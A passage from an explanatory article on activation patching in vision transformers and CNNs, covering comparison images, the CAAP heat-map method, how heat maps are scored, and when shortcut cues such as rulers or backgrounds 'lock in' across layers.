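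When Huang and Chang copied the missing shape's tokens from the two-shape run into the one-shape run, the answer changed from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. Copying the empty tokens at the same positions from the one-shape run into the two-shape run changed the answer from 2 to 1, again only in early layers. Copying the class token changed the answer in both directions, but only in the final layers. By then, attention had probably moved the information about the count from the shapes' positions to the class token.

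The team reports similar patterns across 20 pairs of images. The results all come from one network and very simple pictures, so the exact depths may not apply to photographs. But a researcher who patched only the shape's tokens in a late layer, or only the class token in an early one, would have missed the effect of a shape that the network was counting.

Patching too few tokens can cause the same problem. *Vision-language models* take an image and text as input and produce text. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) compares how such models process pictures of ordinary objects and altered versions of them, such as a yellow banana and a blue one. Patching only the last position in the input, a common choice for language models, left 90% to 98% of the outputs unchanged. Patching all the image tokens had most of the effect of patching the whole input. The information about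 colour was spread across many tokens.

Researchers can also replace part of a layer's computation instead of everything at a position. A transformer layer usually contains several *attention heads*, each with its own attention weights, and a small network called an *MLP* that processes each token separately. The heads and the MLP add their outputs to each token's vector, which is passed from layer to layer. A patch can replace the output of a single head and leave the other contributions unchanged. In a convolutional network, it can replace a single feature map at every position. These options are useful for cues such as scanner noise, which cover the whole image and can't be isolated by patching one region.

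Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching large pieces first, such as everything a layer holds at one position, and moving to smaller ones once the first results show where to look. The most fine-grained version is *path patching*, which replaces only what one part of the network passes to one other part. Suppose patching an early head changes the diagnosis. The head may contribute to the score directly or by changing what a later head computes. Ordinary patching can't distinguish these cases because it changes everything downstream of the early head, but path patching can.

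### Withdrawing a cue and restoring it

The researcher can copy activations in either direction. To *withdraw* a cue, the researcher copies activations from the run without it into the run on the original image. If the score falls, the cue's full effect depended on those activations. To *restore* a cue, the researcher copies activations from the original run into the run on the comparison image. If the score rises, those activations were enough to bring back some of the cue's effect without the cue being in the image. Heimersheim and Nanda call withdrawing a cue *noising* and restoring it *denoising*.

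The results can differ. In an example adapted from Heimersheim and Nanda, a ruler covers two tokens, and a later part of the network uses them to detect rulers. The detector might respond when either token shows a piece of ruler, or only when both do.

| How the detector works | Withdraw one token | Restore one token |
|---|---|---|
| Either token is enough | No effect | Full effect |
| Both tokens are necessary | Full effect | No effect |

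If either token is enough to trigger the detector, withdrawing only one changes nothing. Occlusion has the same problem with redundant cues, but restoring the tokens one at a time identifies both. If the detector needs both tokens, restoring only one has no effect, so the tokens have to be withdrawn one at a time instead. A researcher who doesn't know how the network combines its evidence should therefore test both restoration and withdrawal.

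Patching in an activation can restore an effect that originated in an earlier layer, because late activations contain the results of earlier computation. The extreme case is the class token after the final layer. If the network computes its class scores only from that token, restoring it always brings back 100% of the effect, whatever the cue was.

### An invented example with a ruler

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a vision transformer classifies a photograph of a mole with a ruler beside it. The score is the "malignant" class score minus the "benign" one, so a positive score means the network classifies the mole as malignant. The comparison image shows the same mole without the ruler. The patches replace the activations at the image tokens that cover the ruler.

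| Run | Score | Share of the ruler's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 3.0 | – |
| Ruler removed from the image | 0.5 | total effect: 2.5 |
| Ruler withdrawn at an early layer | 0.75 | (3.0 − 0.75) / 2.5 = 90% removed |
| Ruler withdrawn at a late layer | 2.8 | (3.0 − 2.8) / 2.5 = 8% removed |
| Ruler restored at the early layer | 2.0 | (2.0 − 0.5) / 2.5 = 60% brought back |
| Lesion removed from the image, ruler kept | 2.6 | effect of the lesion: 0.4 |

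Removing the ruler from the image lowers the score from 3.0 to 0.5. The network still classifies the image as malignant, but the probability it assigns to that class falls from 95% to 62%. Without the ruler, the probability could drop below 50% if the rest of the image showed weaker evidence of malignancy.

Patching out the ruler at the early layer removes 90% of the effect, so nearly all of the ruler's influence at that depth still depends on the tokens where the ruler is. The remaining 10% must come from information that had already spread to other tokens, which the patch didn't change.

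At the late layer, the same patch removes only 8%. The network still relies on the ruler, whose total effect on the final score remains 2.5. But by this layer, most of that effect no longer depends on what the ruler's tokens contain. The ruler's influence may have moved to the class token, as in the counting network, but the researcher would have to patch that token to find out. Someone who tested only the late layer might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the ruler.

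Restoring the ruler at the early layer raises the score from 0.5 to 2.0, which is 60% of the effect. These tokens can bring back most, but not all, of the ruler's influence in a photograph without one.

The 90% and the 60% are compatible. Withdrawal leaves information about the ruler only outside the ruler's tokens, and the score is still 0.25 higher than with no ruler. Restoration puts the information only inside those tokens, and the score is 1.5 higher than with no ruler. These add up to 1.75 of the total effect of 2.5. The remaining 0.75 appears only when the information is present in both places. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) treats this kind of interaction as a sign that testing parts one at a time may miss a mechanism.

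Finally, removing the lesion while keeping the ruler lowers the score only from 3.0 to 2.6. In this photograph, the ruler's effect is about six times as large as the lesion's, and the network still gives "malignant" a high score without a lesion. This comparison of total effects is the table's strongest evidence of a shortcut. The patches help trace the ruler's influence through the network. A single photograph cannot show how the network behaves in general, so a real study would repeat these tests on many images.

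### Choosing the comparison image

Every result in the example depends on the photograph without the ruler. If the editing had also lightened the skin, the total effect of 2.5 would have included the effect of lighter skin, and the patches might have carried part of that effect. Researchers can make a comparison image in several ways, which differ in how much they change besides the cue.

Random noise is the easiest corruption to apply, because nobody has to edit a picture. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) add enough noise to all the image tokens to reduce the model's answers to chance, then restore one part of the network at a time. This shows which parts carry visual information in general, but it cannot isolate the effect of a ruler, because the noise also obscures the lesion and the skin.

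Noise can also make a network behave abnormally. Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with swapping a name for a similar one in the language models GPT-2 XL and GPT-2 small. When they looked for the layers involved in recalling facts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak two to five times as high as the one from swapping names. In a separate test on GPT-2 small, the two methods identified different sets of attention heads. One head that normally helps the model appeared to hurt it under noise, and the attention pattern that makes it useful had largely disappeared. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise gave the model inputs unlike any in its training. Their evidence for this is tentative, but they recommend realistic replacements.

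Blurring removes an image's detail but keeps its broad layout, so it is a poor choice for testing cues that survive blurring. The blurred background of a seagull photograph is still blue, so a network that relies on blue backgrounds may barely react. *Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) compared blur with noise in the image-processing parts of vision-language models by restoring individual tokens and measuring the share of the lost score that came back. For the most influential token, the average share in LLaVA-1.5 was 95% with noise and 64% with blur. In Qwen-2.5 it was 54% with noise and 80% with blur. These differences are rough, because the noise results had standard deviations of almost 40 percentage points between repeated runs, but they still show that neither method can serve as a neutral default.

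Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, copy the activations of a small region of a photograph into a run on a blank image and record the class score. They argue that this is better than pasting the region's pixels onto a blank image. Pasted pixels make an unfamiliar picture, and the network has to process them without their surroundings. The copied activations come from a normal run on the full photograph, so they already include information from the surroundings. However, because the blank image has nothing in common with the photograph, a high score shows that the region's activations support the class, but not which things in the photograph gave them that support.

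The comparison image for testing a suspected cue should differ from the original only in that cue. Filling a region with the average colour of the training images removes the cue, but Wang and Lu use this only as a secondary check because the result looks unnatural. Inpainting looks better, but its errors can be harder to notice. Wang and Lu made empty landscapes to put behind photographs of dogs by inpainting the dogs out of other photographs. Because an inpainting model may leave part of the dog behind or generate a new animal, they generated three versions of each landscape and used an object detector to look for dogs and other animals. They kept the version with the weakest detection, but rejected it if it scored 0.20 or more.

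*Recomposed scenes* avoid most of these problems. Because the images in Waterbirds and UrbanCars are composites, researchers can rebuild them with one layer changed. To remove a fire hydrant from an UrbanCars image, Wang and Lu go back to the original background, which still has the pixels that the hydrant covered. To change the background of a Waterbirds image, they paste the bird onto a different scene in the same position. They check that pixels outside the edited region have changed by no more than 1 on average, on a scale from 0 to 255. They also inspect 100 pairs by eye for each editing method, and revise the method if more than 5% of the pairs have faults such as a halo around the bird.

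Even with a perfect recomposition, the total effect can be hard to interpret. A bird has to have some background, so replacing a lake also introduces a new background that can affect the score. In their main experiments, Wang and Lu replace water with land and land with water. If water adds 1 to a waterbird's score and land subtracts 1, the total effect is 2, twice the effect of the water alone. Wang and Lu also describe drawing the new background at random from all the scenes, which gives a more neutral comparison on average.

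*Generated counterfactuals* extend the same idea to properties that have no layer of their own, by using an image model to change one thing in a real photograph. *V-SEAM* (2025) edits objects, their attributes, or the relations between them before patching a vision-language model. Researchers can then test colour separately from shape, for example. However, the generator may also change something else, such as the lighting or texture, and the classifier may respond to that.

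### Changing the object and the cue separately

Patching can only detect what differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a prompt about Angela Merkel, which the model completes with "Germany", and one about Joe Biden, which it completes with "America". Patching between them finds the parts of the network that distinguish the two people, but not the parts that determine that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing in both runs. The same limit applies to *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), which uses a single image with two different prompts. Its patches show how the prompt affects which information the model uses, but not the effect of changing the image.

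This means that patching can miss shortcuts. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a zebra on grassland a "zebra" score of 7, of which the animal contributes 4 and the grass 3. A researcher removes the zebra by inpainting and leaves the grass, and the score falls to 3. The total effect is 4, and patching will trace all of it to the animal, because the 3 points from the grass are in both scores and cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. A pair of images that removes the object and keeps the background therefore cannot expose reliance on the background, since the results would look the same with or without it. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of this kind to find the parts of a network that recognise an object.

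The solution is to use four images, covering every combination of object and cue. In the ruler example, three of the scores are already known. The missing one is for a photograph with neither the lesion nor the ruler. Suppose it is −1.5:

| | With ruler | Without ruler | Effect of the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| With lesion | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Without lesion | 2.6 | −1.5 | 4.1 |
| Effect of the lesion | 0.4 | 2.0 | |

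The fourth image changes the interpretation. With the ruler present, the lesion adds only 0.4 to the score, and the network seems almost to ignore it. Without the ruler, the lesion adds 2.0 and changes the answer from "benign" to "malignant". So the network has learned to use the lesion, but the ruler obscures this because it raises the score on its own, enough to change the answer to "malignant" even when there is no lesion. If the fourth score had been 0.1, the lesion would have added 0.4 with or without the ruler, and the conclusion that the network makes little use of it would have been much stronger.

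Each row and each column of the table also gives a pair of images for activation patching. The images in a row differ only in the ruler, so patching between them traces the ruler's influence, while patching within a column traces the influence of the lesion, the only thing that differs there. A researcher can run the same patches on both kinds of pair to see whether a layer or attention head carries information about the ruler, the lesion, or both. *CIGMA* (Maliha and Hougen, 2026) takes a similar approach to attention heads in vision transformers, using separate counterfactuals for the foreground and the background to calculate how much of a head's influence comes from the background.

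The object is often harder to change than the cue. Inpainting a mole leaves a photograph of bare skin, which belongs to neither class and may be unlike anything in the training data. Replacing the mole with a benign one would stay closer to the classifier's task. In Waterbirds, a researcher can paste a landbird where the waterbird was, but the two birds have different outlines, so the pair of images also differs slightly in the background around the bird.

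Images with several shortcuts need comparison images that cover more combinations of changes. For UrbanCars, Wang and Lu make one comparison image with only the background changed, one with only the accompanying object removed, and one with both changes. If the two cues are redundant, only the image with both changes shows how much the network depends on them.

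## How can activation patching map the image regions behind a prediction?

The experiments in the previous section start from a suspected cue. A researcher without one can patch each part of the image in turn and colour it by the result. This produces a heat map like those from Grad-CAM or occlusion, but based on interventions inside the network. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (CAAP), by Izadi and colleagues, does this for vision transformers.

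### How CAAP builds a map

CAAP uses a blank image as the comparison image, so nobody has to edit the photograph. For a chosen class, it works as follows:

1. Run the network on the photograph and on a white image of the same size, and store the activations from both runs.
2. Pick an image token and the tokens around it, which together form a 3-by-3 block.
3. In the blank run, overwrite the activations of these nine tokens with those from the photograph, at every layer from the first to two-thirds of the way through the network. The other image tokens keep their blank values.
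4. Recompute the class token layer by layer from this mixture. After the two-thirds point, let the remaining layers update the nine tokens as usual.
5. Record the class score as the value of the token at the centre of the block.
6. Repeat for every image token.

CAAP patches layers 1 to 16 of ViT-L, a large vision transformer with 24 layers. It keeps the photograph's activations in place through all 16 layers, so evidence from the block can reach the class token at any of them. Wang and Lu instead patch one layer at a time to see which layers carry a cue's influence.

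The cut-off at two-thirds is a compromise. Izadi and colleagues measured how much the tokens on an object attend to the rest of the object and to the background. In the early layers, these tokens increasingly attend to the rest of the object, which gathers evidence for the class. After the middle layers, they attend more to the background. A token from the last layer therefore contains information about much of the scene, and its score is only weakly tied to its own location. When the researchers varied the cut-off, intermediate depths gave the best maps.

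CAAP includes the neighbouring tokens because a single token among 195 blank ones often gives the class token too little evidence. Every larger block the researchers tried worked better than a single token. However, including the neighbours makes the map less precise. If each token represents a 16-pixel square, each value covers an area 48 pixels wide, about a fifth of a typical input image's width. A strong cue inside one token can raise the values of the eight tokens around it, so the skin beside a ruler may look important too.

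Patching each of 196 blocks separately would take 196 runs. CAAP instead gives the network 196 class tokens in a single run, one for each block. Each token can attend to the photograph's version of its own block and the blank version of everything else. The class tokens cannot attend to one another, so each produces the same score as it would in a separate run. After storing the blank run once, a researcher needs only two runs per photograph, though the second is larger than normal.

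### How researchers score heat maps

Nobody knows what the correct heat map for an ordinary photograph looks like, so researchers use indirect measures.

The *deletion* measure replaces pixels with a constant value, starting with those the map ranks highest, and tracks the class score. If the map gives the highest ranks to the pixels the network uses, the score should fall quickly. The measure is the area under the curve of class score against the fraction of pixels deleted, and lower is better. Suppose a network gives a class a probability of 0.9, and an experimenter deletes the image in four equal steps. With a good map, the probability might fall to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, for an area of 0.26. With a poor one, it might fall to 0.85, 0.8, 0.7 and 0, for an area of 0.70.

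The *insertion* measure starts from a blurred version of the image and reveals the highest-ranked pixels first. The score should rise quickly, so a larger area is better. Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area gives a single number.

The *pointing game* checks whether the map's highest value falls inside a hand-drawn outline of the object. The score is the percentage of images where it does. Unlike insertion and deletion, it doesn't require running the network on changed images.

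Izadi and colleagues compared CAAP with ten other methods on four ViT-L networks with similar designs but different training. They also tested a simpler version of their method, which pastes the pixels of each 3-by-3 block onto a blank image and records the class score. All values in the table are percentages or percentage points, and higher is better.

| Network | Insertion minus deletion: CAAP | Insertion minus deletion: pasted pixels | Pointing game: CAAP | Pointing game: best of the ten | Pointing game: pasted pixels |
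|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 30.8 | 13.9 | 73.4 | 53.1 | 61.7 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 41.5 | 31.5 | 74.2 | 56.3 | 59.4 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 37.0 | 29.6 | 41.4 | 45.3 | 52.3 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 33.3 | 31.2 | 82.8 | 70.3 | 62.5 |

For pasted pixels, the paper's printed differences between insertion and deletion scores don't match the scores themselves, so the table uses differences recalculated from those scores. The recalculation makes CAAP's advantage over pasted pixels smaller, especially on DeiT3.

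CAAP did best on most of the comparisons, but not all. On ViT-B/16, a smaller network, it scored 65.6 in the pointing game, just below the 67.2 of another method, ViT-CX. On DINOv2, CAAP scored lower in the pointing game than two of the ten methods and pasted pixels. It also came third for insertion minus deletion on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult photographs, scoring 20.3 compared with 23.1 for the best method.

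The pointing scores are uncertain because the sample size is unclear. The paper describes samples of 500 images, but nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/128, and the stated margins of error fit a sample of about 128. If that was the sample size, CAAP's four-point loss to the best of the ten methods on DINOv2 is a difference of about five images. Its leads of 18 to 20 points on ViT-L/16 and CLIP are much harder to attribute to chance.

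Black, white, average-coloured, noisy and blurred-noise blank images gave similar insertion and deletion scores, although the pointing scores varied somewhat more. The researchers also adapted CAAP to four convolutional networks. On these networks, its insertion-minus-deletion score was only 0.2 to 2.2 points better than that of a simple occlusion test, which removed each block from the photograph.

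### What a high value means

A CAAP value measures how strongly a block supports the class when the rest of the image is blank, which shows whether the block is sufficient to produce a high score. Occlusion instead measures whether a region is necessary for the score the network gave the full photograph.

The difference matters most when an image has redundant cues, such as the word PORTABLE and the side marker in the earlier example. Occlusion gives both a value of zero, while CAAP can mark both because it tests each one without the other. But CAAP can miss a cue that depends on another. For example, a ruler that raises the "malignant" score only when there is also a dark mole may have no effect in a blank image, even though removing it from the photograph would lower the score.

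A high value therefore doesn't show that the network's answer would change without the region. A watermark could produce a high "carton" score in a blank image but make no difference in a photograph where the carton is clearly visible. To test whether the network relies on the watermark, a researcher still has to remove it from the photograph.

The values also depend on the blank image, and a white image may itself favour some classes. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every method of dividing credit among parts of an input relies on assumptions, including what it compares the input with, and that researchers should report them. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests a different method on a photograph of a dog and a cat, using a coarsely pixelated copy of the photograph as the comparison image. The two classes' scores for that copy differ by no more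 than 0.01. Comparing the class scores for CAAP's blank image in the same way would show whether a class starts with an advantage.

A bigger problem is that a token's activations also describe other parts of the image. Huang and Chang showed this with their shape-counting network, using one image that contained only shape A and another that contained shapes A and B. Copying A's token from a middle layer of the two-shape run into the one-shape run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying it in the other direction changed the answer from 2 to 1. Shape A was the same in both images, so its token must have carried information about whether B was present.

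CAAP copies tokens from middle layers too. In those layers, the tokens on a mole may already contain information about a ruler at the edge of the photograph. The mole would then get a high value partly because of the ruler, which would wrongly reassure a doctor looking at the map. The ruler's value could also reflect evidence from the mole.

Izadi and colleagues see this mixing as CAAP's advantage over pasted pixels, and it may explain why pasted pixels usually score worse. But the mixing also makes it harder to tell which pixels the evidence came from. The cut-off reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the researchers chose it by looking at objects and backgrounds in ordinary photographs. A network trained on X-rays might spread information about a side marker much earlier.

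A researcher who suspects that the ruler is a shortcut can check for this by removing it from the photograph and making a new map. If the values on the mole fall even though its pixels haven't changed, the original values included information about the ruler.

### Why a map of a shortcut should miss the object

Suppose a network recognises cows by the grass around them. The pointing game would count a correct heat map as a miss, because its highest value would be on the grass, but it would score a hit for a method that outlined the cow regardless of what the network used. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) makes this objection to all measures that reward overlap with the object. They measure whether a map looks reasonable to a person, but a network that relies on a shortcut bases its prediction on something a person would not consider reasonable.

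For example, *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes a simple linear classifier for handwritten digits, built so that the pixel in the top left corner had the greatest influence. In a linear classifier, each pixel's contribution is its value multiplied by a known weight, so the correct map is known. That map scored very badly on the pointing game because the corner isn't part of the digit.

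Photographers also tend to put the subject in the middle. *READ* (2026), which tests heat maps for video, notes that annotated objects are often near the centre of the image. A map that always highlighted the centre could therefore score well on overlap even though it contained no information about the network. *READ* recommends reporting overlap alongside measures that test the network's behaviour.

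CAAP's high pointing scores are thus weak evidence that it can find shortcuts. The scores may be high because the networks mostly used the objects and CAAP showed this correctly. They may also reflect CAAP's design, since the cut-off is meant to keep background information out of the object's tokens. Background tokens still get their own values, so CAAP can mark a grassy field or a watermark, but such a map would count as a failure in the pointing game. The low score on DINOv2 could likewise be due to either the map or the network.

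Insertion and deletion are better suited to shortcuts because they don't assume that the object should matter. If the network depends on grass, a map that ranks the grass first will do well on both. However, deletion fills the image with a constant colour, which can change the network's prediction, as Jain and colleagues showed with black squares. Redundant cues are another problem. If a watermark covers ten tokens and any one of them is enough to produce the prediction, the score will stay high until the last one is gone, even if the map ranks all ten correctly.

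A more reliable test uses a network for which the experimenter knows which image regions can affect the score. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) arranges several pictures in a grid and controls which of them are connected to a given class score. Any importance that a heat map assigns to a disconnected picture is therefore wrong. The test can expose these false alarms, but it doesn't involve a network that has learned a shortcut.

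*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) tested heat-map methods on a network trained on birds that all appeared against the sky and dogs that all appeared in front of a bamboo forest. It defined the ideal heat map as one that gives all the credit to the background and none to the animal. It also used a looser standard, which weights the background by the values each method gives it when the animal is absent. By that standard, the maps' similarity to the ideal ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. Because the looser standard partly compares each method with itself, these scores are less impressive than they look.

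Izadi and colleagues mention finding misleading cues as a possible use of CAAP, but none of their experiments, including those in the appendices, use a planted shortcut. Testing this use would require networks that rely on a known cue and others that don't. Adebayo and colleagues made this comparison and found that heat maps often highlighted a hospital tag that the network ignored. CAAP may avoid that error, because a tag that has no influence on the class score should add nothing to it when patched into a blank image. But this needs testing, since the tag's tokens also contain information from the rest of the X-ray.

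### Dropping tokens and comparing them with the object

In the pointing game, a high value outside the object's outline counts against the heat map. Kang and colleagues, who drop one token at a time from the full photograph, instead treat such a value as possible evidence against the network. This makes more sense for finding shortcuts, but only if the map is correct, because a faulty map would make a sound network look unreliable.

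A token's influence is the fall in the correct class's probability from dropping it. Besides the maximum ratio described earlier, which is the largest influence outside the object's box divided by the largest inside it, Kang and colleagues calculate an average ratio:

average ratio = mean influence outside / mean influence inside

The two ratios can differ widely. Suppose a mole covers 20 tokens, each with an influence of 0.02. A ruler covers 4 of the 176 tokens outside the box, each with an influence of 0.06, and the other 172 have none. The maximum ratio is 0.06 / 0.02 = 3, which suggests a shortcut. The average ratio is only about 0.07 because it includes the 172 tokens with no influence. The maximum ratio is therefore much more informative for small cues such as rulers and watermarks.

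Kang and colleagues applied both ratios to the ImageNet validation images, leaving out 11,221 whose boxes covered more than 160 of the 196 tokens. They compared three vision transformers with the same design but different training. One was trained on labelled images. The other two were first trained without labels, DINO by matching the outputs of a second network and MAE by filling in missing parts of images. On the 26,317 images that all three classified correctly, the maximum ratio averaged 0.64 for the first network, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. DINO also had the lowest average ratio. In most cases the most influential token lay on the object, and the training method affected how much the surroundings mattered.

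On the 12,458 images that at least one network got wrong, the maximum ratio was higher for all three networks, at 0.83 to 0.94. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that misleading cues contribute to mistakes, but their more detailed results support this less. For the network trained on labelled images, the maximum ratio rose from 0.88 to 1.63 when the object covered at most 40 tokens, but fell from 0.51 to 0.39 when it covered more than 120. The average ratio fell slightly for that network and more clearly for MAE. Much of the difference may come from small objects, which are hard to recognise anyway. The ratios also concern the probability of the correct class, so they don't show what led a network to choose a wrong one.

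Kang and colleagues compared their token-dropping method with Grad-CAM by masking the 20 tokens that each ranked highest. In the network trained on labelled images, the correct class's probability fell by an average of 0.20 with token dropping and 0.11 with Grad-CAM. This favours token dropping, but the comparison is tilted towards it because it ranks tokens by the same kind of fall.

For the other check, they added noise either to the object or to everything else in 4,375 images and compared how far the probability fell in each case. In 60% to 80% of images, depending on the network and the ratio, the noise test and the token ratios agreed on whether the surroundings mattered more than the object. Chance could account for much of this agreement. If the two tests were independent and each showed that the object mattered more in 80% of images, they would agree 68% of the time.

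Token dropping and CAAP have complementary weaknesses, so a researcher could use them together. If CAAP gives high values to several tokens outside the object, but dropping any one of them changes nothing, the network may be ignoring them in the full photograph, or they may be redundant. Dropping them all at once would help distinguish these cases, because a fall in the score would mean the network was using at least some of them. CAAP would thus help with the main difficulty of searching by occlusion, which is knowing which regions to remove together. Neither paper tests this combination, and the tokens it picks out would only be candidates until someone identified what they show and tested that cue on its own.

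## How can activation patching test reliance on a known cue?

Researchers who already suspect that a classifier relies on a cue can remove it from the image and check whether the class score falls. Activation patching can also show how far into the network the cue's influence still depends on its location in the image. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu test how late in the network they can still undo a cue's effect by changing only the activations at that location. The cues they study are backgrounds in Waterbirds and both backgrounds and accompanying objects in UrbanCars.

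### Following a cue through the layers

Wang and Lu use only pairs of images in which removing the cue lowers the predicted class's score by at least 0.5. Of the pairs that passed their image-quality checks, 51.4% met this condition.

In Waterbirds, the comparison image has the opposite kind of background. If the network correctly recognises a waterbird on land, replacing the land with water will usually raise the "waterbird" score. The filter then discards the pair, even if the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

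For each remaining pair, Wang and Lu remove the cue from one layer at a time by patching the positions it covers (its mask). They then calculate two quantities for each layer.

*Locality* is the share of the difference between the two runs that is still at the cue's location:

L<sub>l</sub> = Σ<sub>u in mask</sub> ‖h<sub>original</sub>(u) − h<sub>comparison</sub>(u)‖ / Σ<sub>all u</sub> ‖h<sub>original</sub>(u) − h<sub>comparison</sub>(u)‖

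Here h(u) is the list of activations at position u in layer l, and ‖·‖ is the length of the difference between two such lists. Suppose a ruler covers two image tokens whose activations differ between the runs by 6 and 4, and the differences at all other tokens add up to 10. Locality is then (6 + 4) / (6 + 4 + 10) = 0.5.

*Withdrawability* is the normalised patch effect of withdrawing the cue, meaning the share of its total effect that the patch undoes:

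W<sub>l</sub> = (s<sub>original</sub> − s<sub>patched</sub>) / (s<sub>original</sub> − s<sub>comparison</sub>)

The s terms are scores for the class the network predicted from the original image. In the ruler example, withdrawability was 90% at the early layer and 8% at the late one.

Locality can be low while withdrawability is high. For example, information about a ruler may reach many other tokens, while the later layers still get most of the information about it that they use from the ruler's own tokens.

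*Lock-in* begins at the first of three consecutive layers where withdrawability is at most 0.2. If the values are 1.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0.15, 0.3, 0.18, 0.1 and 0.05, lock-in begins at the sixth layer, because the value at the fourth layer rises back above 0.2 at the fifth. After lock-in, changing the activations at the cue's location does little to undo the cue's effect, though changing activations elsewhere may still reverse it.

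### How often lock-in occurs

Wang and Lu tested ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, both pretrained on ImageNet and then trained in the ordinary way on each data set. Depth runs from 0 at the first layer they patched to 1 at the last.

| Data set and network | Locality falls before lock-in | Pairs with lock-in | Median depth of lock-in (middle half of pairs) | Gain in worst-group accuracy from correcting before lock-in |
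|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 (0.54–0.69) | 7.4 points |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 (0.50–0.65) | 8.6 points |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 (0.57–0.75) | 6.1 points |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 (0.54–0.71) | 7.0 points |

In the second column, locality has fallen once it is at most half its initial value at two consecutive layers. The percentages cover only pairs in which locality fell and lock-in occurred. In most of these pairs, information about the cue had spread well beyond the cue's location while a local patch could still undo much of the cue's effect.

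The last column comes from a correction method, described below, that fills the cue's location with reconstructed activations. Wang and Lu applied it at every layer and compared the best result before lock-in with the best result after it. The best layer came before lock-in in 83% to 91% of the pairs that locked in. Part of this is expected by chance, because about 60% of the layers come before a typical lock-in point, and they resolved ties in favour of the earlier layer.

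A comparison that doesn't select the best layer supports the same conclusion. The network classified 94.1% of images correctly when corrected at the layer before lock-in, 91.8% at the layer where lock-in began, 89.2% one layer later and 87.1% from three layers later onwards. So local correction starts to work less well at lock-in, although the decline is gradual.

### How much follows from the architecture?

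The standard ViT-B/16 computes its class scores from the class token, as *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the design, describes. The class token has no location in the image, so Wang and Lu always leave it outside the mask. After the last layer, nothing in the image tokens can reach the class scores any more. Patching them there leaves the score exactly as it was:

s<sub>patched</sub> = s<sub>original</sub>, so W = 0

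This holds for every cue, including a lesion that the network is supposed to use. One layer earlier, the image tokens have only one round of attention left to affect the class token. The network's structure therefore causes some loss of withdrawability, so finding such a loss doesn't show whether the network relies on a shortcut.

The architecture guarantees only part of this result, and the timing is an empirical finding about the network. The architecture fixes withdrawability at zero only at the last layer, while lock-in requires three low values in a row. The median depth of 0.57 is also about the seventh of the transformer's 12 layers. By then, the background's effect no longer depended mainly on the background's own tokens, although five more layers of attention could still have used them.

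Networks that use only intended features can show a similar pattern. Huang and Chang's shape-counting transformer had no shortcut to lock in. In one test, they copied a shape's token from a four-shape image into a run on an image that contained only that shape. This changed the answer at layers 6 to 8 (counting from 0) but had no lasting effect at layers 9 to 11. Wang and Lu didn't measure lock-in for the bird or the car. If the bird's influence locks in at the same depth as the background's, lock-in describes how the network processes images in general.

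The published figures also don't quite fit the standard architecture. In the table, 6.9% of the transformer's Waterbirds pairs and 10.6% of its UrbanCars pairs had no lock-in. Withdrawability in these pairs should still have reached zero at the last layer, which would put them in the paper's category of irregular pairs that dip below 0.2 without staying there. They would make up 4.4% of pairs when averaged over the four combinations of data set and network, but the paper puts only 3.3% in that category. Some of the transformer's pairs must therefore be among the 6.8% whose withdrawability never falls to 0.2, which should be impossible.

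One possible explanation is that this transformer computed its class scores differently. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* found that averaging the image tokens worked about as well as using a class token. With averaging, patching image tokens after the last layer could still change the score, so the effect would not have to be zero.

ResNet-50 averages its final grid of activations, so its withdrawability doesn't have to be zero at the last layer. This makes its results better evidence that lock-in is more than a product of the architecture. However, the results are surprising for a cue as large as a background. Suppose a bird fills a quarter of the image, or about 12 of the 49 positions in the final grid. Because the score depends on the average, withdrawability at the last layer is the background positions' share of the score difference. If it is still below 0.2 there, the 12 positions on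 the bird must carry more than 80% of the background's effect, or on average at least 12 times as much per position as those on the background. Filtering does bring information about the background into the bird's positions, but the water or forest itself is in the other 37, so this result needs independent replication.

### How firm is the depth of lock-in?

The depth varies little between the four combinations and depends more on the choice of threshold. With a withdrawability threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the median depth across all four rises from 0.62 to 0.69, and the share of pairs with lock-in falls from 89.9% to 78.6%. With a threshold of 0.3, the depth is 0.56 and the share is 94.1%. Lock-in comes 0.05 later in UrbanCars than in Waterbirds for both networks. This difference is less than one layer, so it is weak evidence that networks process the two data sets' cues differently.

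The choice of comparison image also affects the depth at which an image locks in. Wang and Lu repeated the test with backgrounds drawn at random, regardless of their type. Across 2,312 pairs, images that locked in late with one kind of comparison image tended to do so with the other (rank correlation 0.79). The median difference in depth for the same image was 0.11, or one to two layers. The ordering of images is therefore fairly reliable, but an individual image's depth is only approximate.

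Wang and Lu ran several controls to check that the pattern was specific to the cue:

- They replaced the background with another of the same type, such as one lake with another.
- They patched neighbouring or randomly chosen regions of the same size as the cue.
- They enlarged the mask around the cue.

Same-type backgrounds and random regions did not reproduce the pattern, while neighbouring regions reproduced part of it. The region controls can only work for small cues, because a background that fills more than half of the picture leaves no room for another region of the same size. Wang and Lu leave out pairs with such backgrounds.

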